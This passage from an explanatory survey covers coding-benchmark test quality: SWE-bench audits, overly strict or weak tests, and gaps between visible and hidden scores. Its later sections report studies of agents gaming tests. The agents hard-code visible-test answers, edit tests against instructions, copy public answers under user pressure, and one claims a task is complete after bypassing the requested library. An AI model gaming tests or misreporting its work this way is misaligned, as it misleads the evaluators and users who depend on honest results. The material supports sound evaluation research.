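| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 3% |

The original tests accepted 39 percent of the wrong patches by Claude 4.5 Opus but only 3 percent of those by Llama 4 Scout. This is probably partly because weak models often write patches that don't work at all, which almost any test will reject, while strong models' wrong patches are more often nearly right. A test suite's false-pass rate therefore depends on the agent being tested, and a suite that was good enough for the models of 2024 may miss many of the mistakes that better models make.

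### Where weak tests come from

SWE-bench's tests come from pull requests, where developers wrote them to show that a bug fix works and to stop the bug from returning. A developer who has just fixed a bug knows how the new code works and has no reason to imagine every other way someone might get it wrong. A colleague may also review the change before the project accepts it, so the test is not the only safeguard. But the benchmark uses the same tests to separate all correct patches from all incorrect ones, including patches by agents that approach the problem quite differently.

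Choosing tasks more carefully has not solved this problem. The engineers who reviewed tasks for SWE-bench Verified were mainly looking for unclear issues and tests that would reject correct work. UTBoost found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, and SWE-ABS found them in 251. Even experienced engineers have difficulty telling whether a set of tests is complete, because they have to think of mistakes that nobody has made yet.

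Harder tasks don't always have better tests either. Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires larger code changes and covers four programming languages. The best agent solved 45.9 percent of Pro, compared with 78.8 percent of Verified. Yet the strengthened tests lowered the agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points on the Pro tasks and 14.6 points on Verified.

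The comparison is not exact, because the researchers chose only Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, whereas Verified includes tasks that no agent passed, which cannot contribute to the drop. Still, Pro's tests also come from pull requests, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more thorough.

### An audit of contest tests

People who write tests for programming contests know that the tests will have to judge many different programs, so these tests should let fewer mistakes through. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) checked this on 106 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. The sample was 20,375 C++ submissions that AtCoder had accepted, with up to 200 per problem.

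Five coding agents wrote new tests, with up to 50 inputs per problem. Each agent saw only the problem statement and one accepted solution. It did not see the official tests or the submissions under audit, so it could not tailor an input to a particular program. The researchers then ran the submissions on the new inputs and put every apparent failure through a series of checks:

1. Eight accepted solutions, all with different code, had to supply the expected output by majority vote. If there was a dispute, the researchers compared more submissions or used a slow program that tries every possibility.
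2. A validator had to confirm that the input was legal. A language model wrote one for each problem from the statement alone, without seeing the inputs it would later judge. If a problem promises a network without loops, for example, an input with a loop proves nothing.
3. The failure had to recur when the researchers ran the program again on a fixed Linux system.
4. The difference could not be a small rounding error in a decimal number.

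OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-5.4, produced 729 repeatable failures. The researchers withdrew 125 of them after a larger vote favored the submission; almost all of these were on one problem where the eight reference solutions had been misleading. They removed another 15 because of rounding. The remaining 589 wrong submissions made up 2.9 percent of the sample; 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. As a further check, a language model wrote new solutions without seeing the expected outputs, and these solutions agreed with the expected output in every case.

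The five agents together exposed 906 wrong submissions, or 4.4 percent of the sample. One researcher reviewed 203 of these findings by hand and overturned none, which puts the share of mistaken findings below about 2 percent. The true number of wrong submissions may be higher, since other inputs could expose more.

The legality check mattered most. It removed 1,094 submissions that had failed only on illegal inputs, and without it the audit would have reported over twice as many wrong programs. SWE-ABS has no comparable check, because a GitHub issue rarely states which inputs are legal. The contest figures are also much lower than those for SWE-bench, which is expected because contest tests are designed to judge many programs. But the program authors, tasks and auditing methods all differ, so the size of the gap means little.

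### Can agents replace the official tests?

Xie and colleagues also ran the agents' tests on 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected, excluding those that failed only by exceeding the time limit. The official tests caught 93.6 percent of them, and the five agents' tests caught 91.9 to 93.2 percent. Random inputs, again up to 50 per problem, caught 82.7 percent. Codex's tests missed 1,136 submissions that the official tests caught. The researchers concluded that the official tests remained the stronger single set of tests and that the agents' tests should supplement them.

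This comparison favours the official tests, because the sample consists of programs that they had already rejected. The official tests scored below 100 percent mainly because they had rejected some programs only for running too long, which did not count here. The search for wrong submissions that the official tests had accepted has the opposite bias, because those tests had missed all of them. The two counts for Codex, 589 and 1,136, come from different samples, so the difference between them does not show which tests are better overall, but the counts do show that each set of tests catches mistakes that the other misses.

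Xie and colleagues also took 41 recent problems from Codeforces, which publishes only a few sample tests per problem and not the full official set. Language models wrote 596 solutions that passed the samples, and at least 63 of these were wrong. With 50 inputs per problem, tests written by a Claude agent caught 95 percent of the 63. Tests from CodeContests+, an earlier system that also uses a language model, caught 81 percent, and inputs made in the style of EvalPlus caught 71 percent. These percentages may be too high, because the 63 include only wrong solutions that at least one of the methods in the comparison caught.

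## How often do hidden tests reject correct solutions?

A hidden test can fail a solution that meets every requirement in the task description. Usually the test requires an implementation detail that isn't in the description, or it checks behaviour that wasn't part of the task. OpenAI found both faults in SWE-bench Verified and gives an example of each.

One task concerns pyreverse, a tool in the pylint project that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds, and asked for the diagrams to show them. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name, but the user's report doesn't mention this function. If an agent corrects the diagrams with a differently named helper, or without one, the import fails and none of the tests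 in that file can run.

The other task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that finds the whole numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The function left out x = 0, which is a solution when a is a multiple of p. The task describes only this bug, but the pull request also resolved two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often added the missing solution but failed the tests for the other two.

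Hidden tests can reject a correct solution over a very small detail. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task in which a date form crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The issue specifies only that the crash should stop, but the test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0". It therefore rejects a fix that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates.

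*Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test cases, which are fair, from hidden requirements, which are not. If the task is to write a program that reads JSON and CSV files, graders may test it on a JSON file the agent has never seen, but they should not test it on YAML files.

In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) found that 25 of the 98 tasks in a benchmark had a test that depended on a name or file path that the agent could neither read in the task description nor infer. Ding also took reference solutions that pass their tests and withheld one name that the description doesn't give. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled.

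### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks, although every task had passed an earlier screening by three experts.

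| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require unstated implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functionality missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason models fail. If the reviewers judged the 82 flawed tasks correctly, at least 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, since the audit left out 362 tasks. Even a task that o3 always solved may have an overly strict test, if o3 happened to make the same choices as the human developers.

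### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Along with its February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported similar problems there. The audit worked as follows:

1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as suspicious.
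2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which sometimes settles a question that the description leaves open. A researcher then made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the 731.
3. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before they looked at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1 percent.

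The audit found four main kinds of flaw:

- *Overly strict tests* enforce implementation details that the task doesn't specify.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little, so incomplete fixes pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

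The share of broken tasks includes those with low-coverage tests, which can let incorrect work pass rather than reject correct work. The engineers chose low coverage as the main flaw for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review. Without those tasks, the broken shares are close, at 24.7 and 23.3 percent.

OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of all the tasks were broken and withdrew its five-month-old recommendation of Pro. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not release its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check them. But Aggarwal and Hu cite a separate project that revised 102 of the 731 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

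### Testing every task for strictness

Both OpenAI audits concentrated on tasks that already looked suspicious. Aggarwal and Hu covered all 500 Verified tasks and all 731 public Pro tasks. They asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to suppose that several competent developers who know the project each write a correct fix from the description alone, and to judge whether every fix would pass the tests. The models saw the description and the tests but not the human patch, and they rated each task from 1 (fine) to 4 (much too strict). Aggarwal and Hu counted a task as too strict if both models gave it at least a 3.

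On 206 tasks with known labels, this method identified 89 percent of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the others. The labeled tasks were clear cases, so the method may do worse on borderline ones. It flagged 117 Verified tasks (23 percent) and 258 Pro tasks (35 percent).

The researchers then checked the Verified flags by running code. They collected 2,186 patches, written by 30 leading agents, that had failed a flagged task's fail-to-pass tests but passed every pass-to-pass test. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the test requirements that the issue left open. The revised tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the human patch and the agents' patches that had passed before. Of the 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61 percent) passed the revised tests.

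In one of these tasks, Django's login form had lost the limit on the length of a username. The original test required the number 255 in an internal setting. Many agents stored the text "255" instead, which produces the same web page. After the test was changed, 22 of the 23 patches that had failed passed.

The 30 agents failed 3,838 of their 15,000 attempts at Verified tasks, so the 1,331 patches make up 35 percent of the failures. If these patches and all those that originally passed were correct, the tests rejected about 11 percent of correct patches. But some of the 1,331 may be wrong in ways that the loosened tests no longer check.

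### Why the estimates differ

Some earlier estimates are much lower. In June 2025 Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that 5 to 10 percent of Verified tasks were flawed. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading agents had solved and judged 14 to be flawed. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gave an estimate of 6 percent for the whole benchmark, and applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved raised the estimate to 10 percent.

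Brand and Denain found flaws in 35 percent of hard tasks, compared with OpenAI's 59.4 percent. At 35 percent, 48 of OpenAI's 138 tasks would have been counted as flawed, or about 10 percent of the benchmark. The gap between 10 percent and OpenAI's 16 percent therefore comes mostly from how often the reviewers found fault with a hard task. Brand and Denain were fairly strict. For example, they counted a task as flawed because its issue mentions negative hours while the tests also cover negative minutes. OpenAI had more reviewers per task, who may have noticed more problems.

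In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) reviewed all 500 Verified tasks by hand and found 68 where the issue and the pull request did not match. The tests required exact wording in only one of these, whereas OpenAI found 49 tasks with unstated implementation details among just 138. Wang, Xu and He usually treated an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer had asked for more information, so a missing function name would not normally count. They also counted 30 tasks where the human fix was faulty or incomplete.

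| Estimate | Tasks examined | What counts as a flaw | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, Verified | 40 that five agents failed | Unclear issue or restrictive tests | 5–10%, extrapolated |
| Wang, Xu and He, Verified | All 500 | Issue and pull request don't match | 13.6% |
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently | Material flaw in tests or description | At least 16% |
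| Aggarwal and Hu, Verified | All 500 | Tests could reject a reasonable fix | 23% |
| OpenAI, Pro | 286 flagged by a filter | Any serious flaw, including weak tests | 27–34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Pro | All 731 | Tests could reject a reasonable fix | 35% |

These figures are shares of tasks, not of correct patches. An overly strict test still accepts some correct patches, because some agents make the choice it requires. On average, the 30 leading agents solved 31 percent of the Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged and 88 percent of the others.

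Maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in Verified, instead reviewed 31 patches that the automated grader had failed. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task (3.7 percent). With so few tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost 0 to 19 percent. The maintainers were also deciding whether to merge each patch, which is a stricter standard than whether the code works. They turned down about a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted. The choice of projects probably doesn't explain the low figure, since Aggarwal and Hu flagged 22 of the 95 tasks from these three projects (23 percent), the same share as in the whole benchmark.

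### Strict tests and lenient tests

Stricter tests reduce false passes but can add false fails. Suppose the task of finding the second-largest distinct number also requires the function to make clear when no such number exists. For the list [7, 7], one program returns `None`, another stops with a clear error message, and a third wrongly returns 7. A test that expects `None` rejects the third program, but it also rejects the second, which is correct. Deleting the test lets all three pass. A better test would accept `None` or a clear error and reject any number.

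The table shows how this choice can affect a score. An agent makes 100 attempts, of which 60 are correct.

| Tests | Correct attempts rejected | Wrong attempts accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 72% |
| Moderate | 6 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 60% |
| Strict | 12 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 50% |

One in ten of the patches that the moderate tests accept is wrong, but the tests still give exactly the right score because they reject an equal number of correct patches.

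Verified has large errors in both directions. Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests lowered the scores of 30 leading agents by an average of 14.6 percentage points. Loosening the flagged tests would raise the scores of a similar group by 8.9 points if every newly accepted patch counted as correct. Both adjustments rely on a language model to interpret what each issue requires.

Aggarwal and Hu also measured the effect of loosening tests that were probably fair. They took 79 tasks that neither model had flagged and made Claude Opus 5.5 remove one requirement from each. Of 417 failed patches on these tasks, 120 (29 percent) then passed, most of them on five tasks. On four of those five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered. When the model was free to leave the tests alone, it changed none of them.

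Even when a test needs loosening, the new version can be too permissive. One issue called for pylint to store its data in a particular folder, but the test required a different one, and none of the 30 agents passed. The loosened test accepted all 30 patches, but it would also accept a patch that put the data in a temporary folder, which the issue gives no reason to do.

Adding tests can cause correct solutions to be rejected. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark of web services, used one agent to write harder tests and another to compare them with the written specification. The second agent removed 113 candidate tests, most often because the first had read too much into the task or tested behaviour that the specification didn't support.

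Another remedy is to correct the task description. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 17,861 tasks for training coding agents. In 6.9 percent of them, the tests were otherwise sound but required behaviour that the issue never mentioned, so the researchers rewrote the issue and kept the tests. In a separate 30 percent, a plausible but wrong patch got full marks.

This avoids false fails without letting more wrong patches through. However, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that a more explicit description also changes the task, because the agent no longer has to work from the original report. Adding detail may also not be enough. Pro adds lists of requirements and interfaces to its issues, and its creators acknowledge that its tests can still reject valid solutions. Ding found almost no unstated names or paths in benchmarks whose authors had screened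 the tasks or written them to fit the tests, but found them in at least a third of tasks whose descriptions were release notes or summaries written by a language model.

### How false fails limit scores

Suppose that a share u of a benchmark's tasks have tests that an agent can pass only by matching an unstated detail, and that the agent guesses this detail with probability h. Even if it solves every other task, its expected score is

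maximum score = 1 − u(1 − h)

If the 82 flawed tasks in Verified all worked this way, u would be 16.4 percent. An agent that never guessed the missing detail could score at most 83.6 percent, and one that guessed it a fifth of the time could reach about 87 percent. A score well above this limit would suggest that the agent knew something about the human fix or its tests, probably from its training data.

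Models have scored as high as 80.3 percent on Pro's public tasks. If 23.3 to 24.7 percent of those tasks have flaws other than low coverage, a model with that score must have passed at least 15 to 20 percent of the flawed ones, even if it solved every other task. Good guesses could explain some of these passes, since many agents follow the same conventions as human developers. More than 90 percent of leading agents solved four Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu had flagged for details such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message. Guessing is a less plausible explanation when nothing in the issue or the code suggests the detail, and OpenAI found signs of memorised solutions when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

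The limit also makes it harder to compare the best agents, because flawed tasks make up a larger share of the tasks they still fail. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85 percent of the tasks that none of the 30 leading agents solved, but only 5 percent of those that at least 90 percent of the agents solved. If every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as correct, 28 of the 30 agents would change rank, by up to ten places.

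## How do agents overfit to the tests they can see?

An agent can usually run some tests while it works, and it tends to keep editing until they pass, so the finished program may fit those tests better than it fits the task. Suppose again that the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and that the agent can see the test [3, 1, 2]. Here are three incorrect programs that pass it.

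| Program | Visible test [3, 1, 2], expected 2 | Hidden test [5, 5, 4], expected 4 | New input [9, 2, 6], expected 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(xs)[-2]` | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| `max(xs) - 1` | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| `2 if xs == [3, 1, 2] else 0` | 2 | 0 | 0 |

They pass for different reasons:

- `sorted(xs)[-2]` is an *honest shortfall*. The agent tried to solve the task but overlooked repeated values.
- `max(xs) - 1` is *overfitting to tests*. The agent noticed that the expected answer is one less than the largest number and wrote code that fits this pattern.
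- The program that compares `xs` with [3, 1, 2] is *special-casing*. It recognises the test input and returns the expected answer without computing anything.

All of them pass the visible test, as a correct program would. The honest attempt, `sorted(xs)[-2]`, fails the hidden test, while `max(xs) - 1` passes because the two largest distinct numbers in [5, 5, 4] also happen to differ by one. The scores also don't show why an agent wrote the code it did. If the agent had tried one list position after another until the visible test passed, `sorted(xs)[-2]` would be overfitting too. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the code and sometimes the trace.

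### Program repair before language models

Researchers measured overfitting in *automated program repair* years before coding agents existed. A repair tool such as GenProg takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It makes many random patches by deleting code or copying code from elsewhere in the program, keeps those that pass more tests, and recombines them until one passes every test or time runs out.

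In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality.

| Tool | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a patch that passed the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
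|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Many of the reported repairs had never produced the right output, even on the tests. Some test scripts didn't check what the program printed, only that it ended without an error code. Of the 110 GenProg patches that did produce the right outputs on the tests, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion. If a feature crashes in one test and no other test uses it, deleting the feature makes every test pass. Some of these deletions created new security holes.

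Qi and colleagues then reran GenProg with better tests that exposed each of its earlier incorrect patches, and it found no patches. The stronger tests eliminated the false passes but didn't make GenProg better at repairing programs, either because its random edits could not produce the correct repairs or because its search could not find them.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues borrowed a method from machine learning, giving a repair tool one set of tests and grading its patches with another. Their 998 faulty programs came from students in an introductory C course, and each of the six assignments had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to run every branch of a reference solution.

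The patches often broke behaviour that the tool's own tests did not cover. If a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one. Tests with lower code coverage led to more overfitting, and tests written from the requirements led to better patches than generated tests did.

The students overfitted about as much as the tools. They could submit their homework as often as they liked, and the grading system showed them only how many tests had passed. So overfitting doesn't require access to the text of the tests. It doesn't require intent to cheat either, since GenProg only makes random changes and keeps the ones that score well.

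Overfitting remained a problem after these tools. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a 2018 study in which 73 to 81 percent of patches overfitted, and *ComPass* (2026) still describes overfitting as a significant challenge in program repair.

### The gap between visible and hidden scores

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to coding agents that build large programs. In each of its 30 tasks, the agent must build a complete system that meets a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a program that reads JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

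The agent can run the visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The hidden tests combine these features. For an SQL database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The agent's specification states that people will combine features this way. The reference solutions pass every test. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

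For a program c, the researchers define the gap as

Δ(c) = s_visible(c) − s_hidden(c)

where each s is the share of tests that the program passes. A program that passes all the visible tests and 60 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

The experiments covered about 2,000 runs with three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, the last with several different models). In each run, one of three search procedures repeatedly asked the agent to improve its program. Two of the procedures used the visible score to decide which version to keep. Visible scores were close to 100 percent in most settings, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden scores averaged roughly 43 to 48 points below its visible scores, depending on the search procedure.

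Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. According to the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the body of the paper, the figure is 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, so it does not describe a typical run. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so code size explains only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines.

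One of the largest gaps between visible and hidden test scores came from special-casing. On the task of building a C compiler, Codex produced a 2,900-line program that looked up each visible test in a table and returned a stored result. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the real compiler because the table-based program scored higher on the visible tests.

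When the researchers inspected a selection of programs, they found few deliberate exploits like this one. More often, features worked separately but not together. In one SQL database, the code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table. This database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not think the agent was deliberately gaming the tests.

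More work on a program did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. The group had seen a similar pattern in an earlier study, where agents tried to speed up routines for graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each routine ran by itself, while a private measure timed the training of a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a gain on the visible measure but not the private one rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100.

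The researchers also added visible tests that combine features. This cut the gap for the SQL database from 35 to 9 points, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points, and the gaps for several other tasks hardly changed. As with GenProg, better tests helped only where the agent could write a better program.

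### Does a gap mean that the agent cheated?

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, because the hidden tests add no new requirements. Two months earlier, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, had argued that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is "not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". Ordinary mistakes can also produce that result.

For example, small models that could see up to three tests per problem wrote two functions that pass the visible tests but are wrong in general. The first checks whether its input is one of the two lists in the visible tests. If so, it returns the expected number, and otherwise it returns 0. The second adds up how long a series of attacks leaves a player poisoned. It miscounts attacks that overlap, but none of the attacks in the visible tests do. Only the first function is special-casing, because it recognises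 the test inputs.

A calculation supports the objection. Suppose that an honest agent gets each feature right 95 percent of the time, that errors are independent, and that each visible test checks one feature while each hidden test needs four. The agent will pass 95 percent of the visible tests but only 81 percent of the hidden ones (0.95⁴). The gap is about 14 points, even though the agent did not overfit.

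*SpecBench* includes a real case of this size. Anthropic's Claude had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a separate collection of more than 900 test programs. When Zhao and colleagues ran the compiler on their own tests, it passed 97.8 percent of the visible ones and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. Neither the visible tests nor the collection used to develop the compiler covered such programs.

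The researchers count this gap as reward hacking too, but nobody had optimised the compiler for SpecBench's visible tests. Its developers had never tested it on invalid programs. That is a serious fault in a compiler, and hidden tests should expose it, but it isn't evidence that the agent tried to game a score.

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) reviewed 14 solutions to contest problems that had passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacking. Three were *heuristics*, which use a shortcut that works for many inputs but not all. Four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. An evaluator who called all 14 cheating would have been wrong about the four honest attempts. The sample is small, and the proportions will differ for other tasks.

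The gap is better understood as a measure of how much the visible score overstates a program's quality. This also fits SpecBench's finding that weaker models have larger gaps. Weaker models reach nearly the same visible scores as stronger models but are worse at making features work together.

A small gap does not rule out cheating either. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, however the agent wrote it. If an agent copies the answers to the visible tests but also does the task well, its hidden score may be almost as high as its visible one.

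### How often do agents cheat?

To count cheating separately from honest mistakes, researchers have to examine the code or design tasks on which only cheating can succeed. Gabor and colleagues examined the code that agents wrote for 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They let each agent read and edit most of the tests but held back 30 percent, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent. A person reviewed every solution that an automatic check or a language model had flagged.

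| Agent | Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | Heuristics, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 0% | 2 of 9 |

On the ambiguous problems, the tests either accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On some of them, an agent could hardly pass without copying the expected answer. Tests that reject correct solutions can therefore also encourage special-casing, though nine problems are too few to estimate the effect precisely.

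In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench to contradict the task descriptions. In the running example, this would mean changing the expected answer for [3, 1, 2] from 2 to 3. They instructed the agent to follow the task description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that was wrong, so it could pass only by breaking these instructions.

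GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer in the tests had been changed, but only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with the same kind of change. It passed 54 percent of the SWE-bench tasks when the tests required two contradictory results. Some agents edited the tests, while others recognised the test inputs or interfered with how the tests compared results.

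These rates come from tasks that agents cannot pass honestly, so they do not predict how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gabor and colleagues add that correcting a faulty test might be helpful if nobody had forbidden it. The instructions made a large difference. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under looser instructions and 1 percent under the strictest. On the SWE-bench version, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help cut its cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

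Pressure from the user can have the opposite effect. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 13 agents to improve machine-learning programs on 34 tasks. The agents could see the correct answers for a public evaluation set but not for a private one. For up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each agent had used the public answers as a shortcut, for example by copying them into its predictions.

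It found such exploitation in 403 of 1,326 runs (30 percent), though the paper's conclusion gives the number as 462. The true number may be higher, because in a comparison with human reviewers GPT-5.4 missed 15 cases and wrongly flagged only two.

Chen and colleagues varied the user's tone in a smaller experiment, with four agents attempting three tasks once at each level.

| User's tone | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average round of first exploitation |
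|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3 of 12 | 19.67 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.17 |
| Demanding | 9 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.17 |

With only 12 runs at each level, the partial reversal under abuse could be due to chance. An explicit ban on using the public answers had a much clearer effect, reducing the runs with exploitation from 12 of 12 to 1 of 12. A softer reminder that the answers were for evaluation reduced them only to 9 of 12.

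In this study, agents that did better on the private data exploited the public answers more often (a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds), whereas in SpecBench the stronger models had smaller gaps. The two findings are compatible because SpecBench's gap includes honest failures, which become less common as models improve. One of Chen and colleagues' examples also shows why a gap is a poor test for cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the public answers on a Russian text task and scored 1.00 on the public data and 0.97 on the private data. When the instructions forbade copying, it scored 0.97 on both, so copying widened the gap by only 0.03.

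Training can make cheating more common. Khalifa and colleagues studied this with an arithmetic game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives a file for its answer and a file with the test, and it can change both. The researchers fine-tuned small models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in about 1.2 percent of them, and then rewarded the models for passing the test. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating on 96 percent of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training, its cheating rate stayed near zero.

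The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. After training on the game, a related model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, showed signs of cheating in 41 percent of the HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 4 percent before any of this training. A language model judged which solutions showed these signs, and its judgments had moderate to substantial agreement with those of human reviewers.

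### Correct behaviour in the wrong place

An agent can also pass every test without cheating and still not deliver what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table for web pages, switching from React to Angular, another web toolkit. They asked for a library of reusable parts that other programmers could put into their own pages.

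The 222 tests clicked through a demonstration page and checked that the table behaved like the original. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run these tests while it worked. The agent saw each test's name and whether the test passed, but not the test's code. In the other six runs, the agent had no access to the tests, and the researchers ran them afterwards. Each run used GitHub's Copilot with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

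Without the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. In the other run, the agent never ran the tests and built a real library that passed 161.

The researchers then checked whether the demonstration page actually used the library for four functions, such as sorting and selecting rows. In seven of the 12 runs, at least one function worked only because the agent had written it directly into the page. The library's version was missing or unused. One agent put everything into a single 1,758-line file, with no library, and reported that the work was complete.

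To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. In one run where the page bypassed the library, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a run where the page used the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

The researchers do not call this cheating, because the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them all. It is still a form of overfitting, since the agents produced the tested behaviour but not the reusable parts the task required. The study covers only one task and two agents, and Claude built a fully working library in four of its six runs with the tests, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) cites the problem as an example of a more general limitation, that tests cannot measure a program's design.

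### What hidden tests catch

Hiding all the tests prevents most of this behaviour but deprives the agent of useful feedback. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding them reduced cheating to almost zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored the scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but they could still recognise test inputs. A compromise is to show some tests and hide others, and how well this works depends on how the two sets differ.

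Almost any new input will expose simple special-casing, as it did with the table-based C compiler. On clear problems, Gabor and colleagues found no hard-coded solution that passed all the hidden tests.

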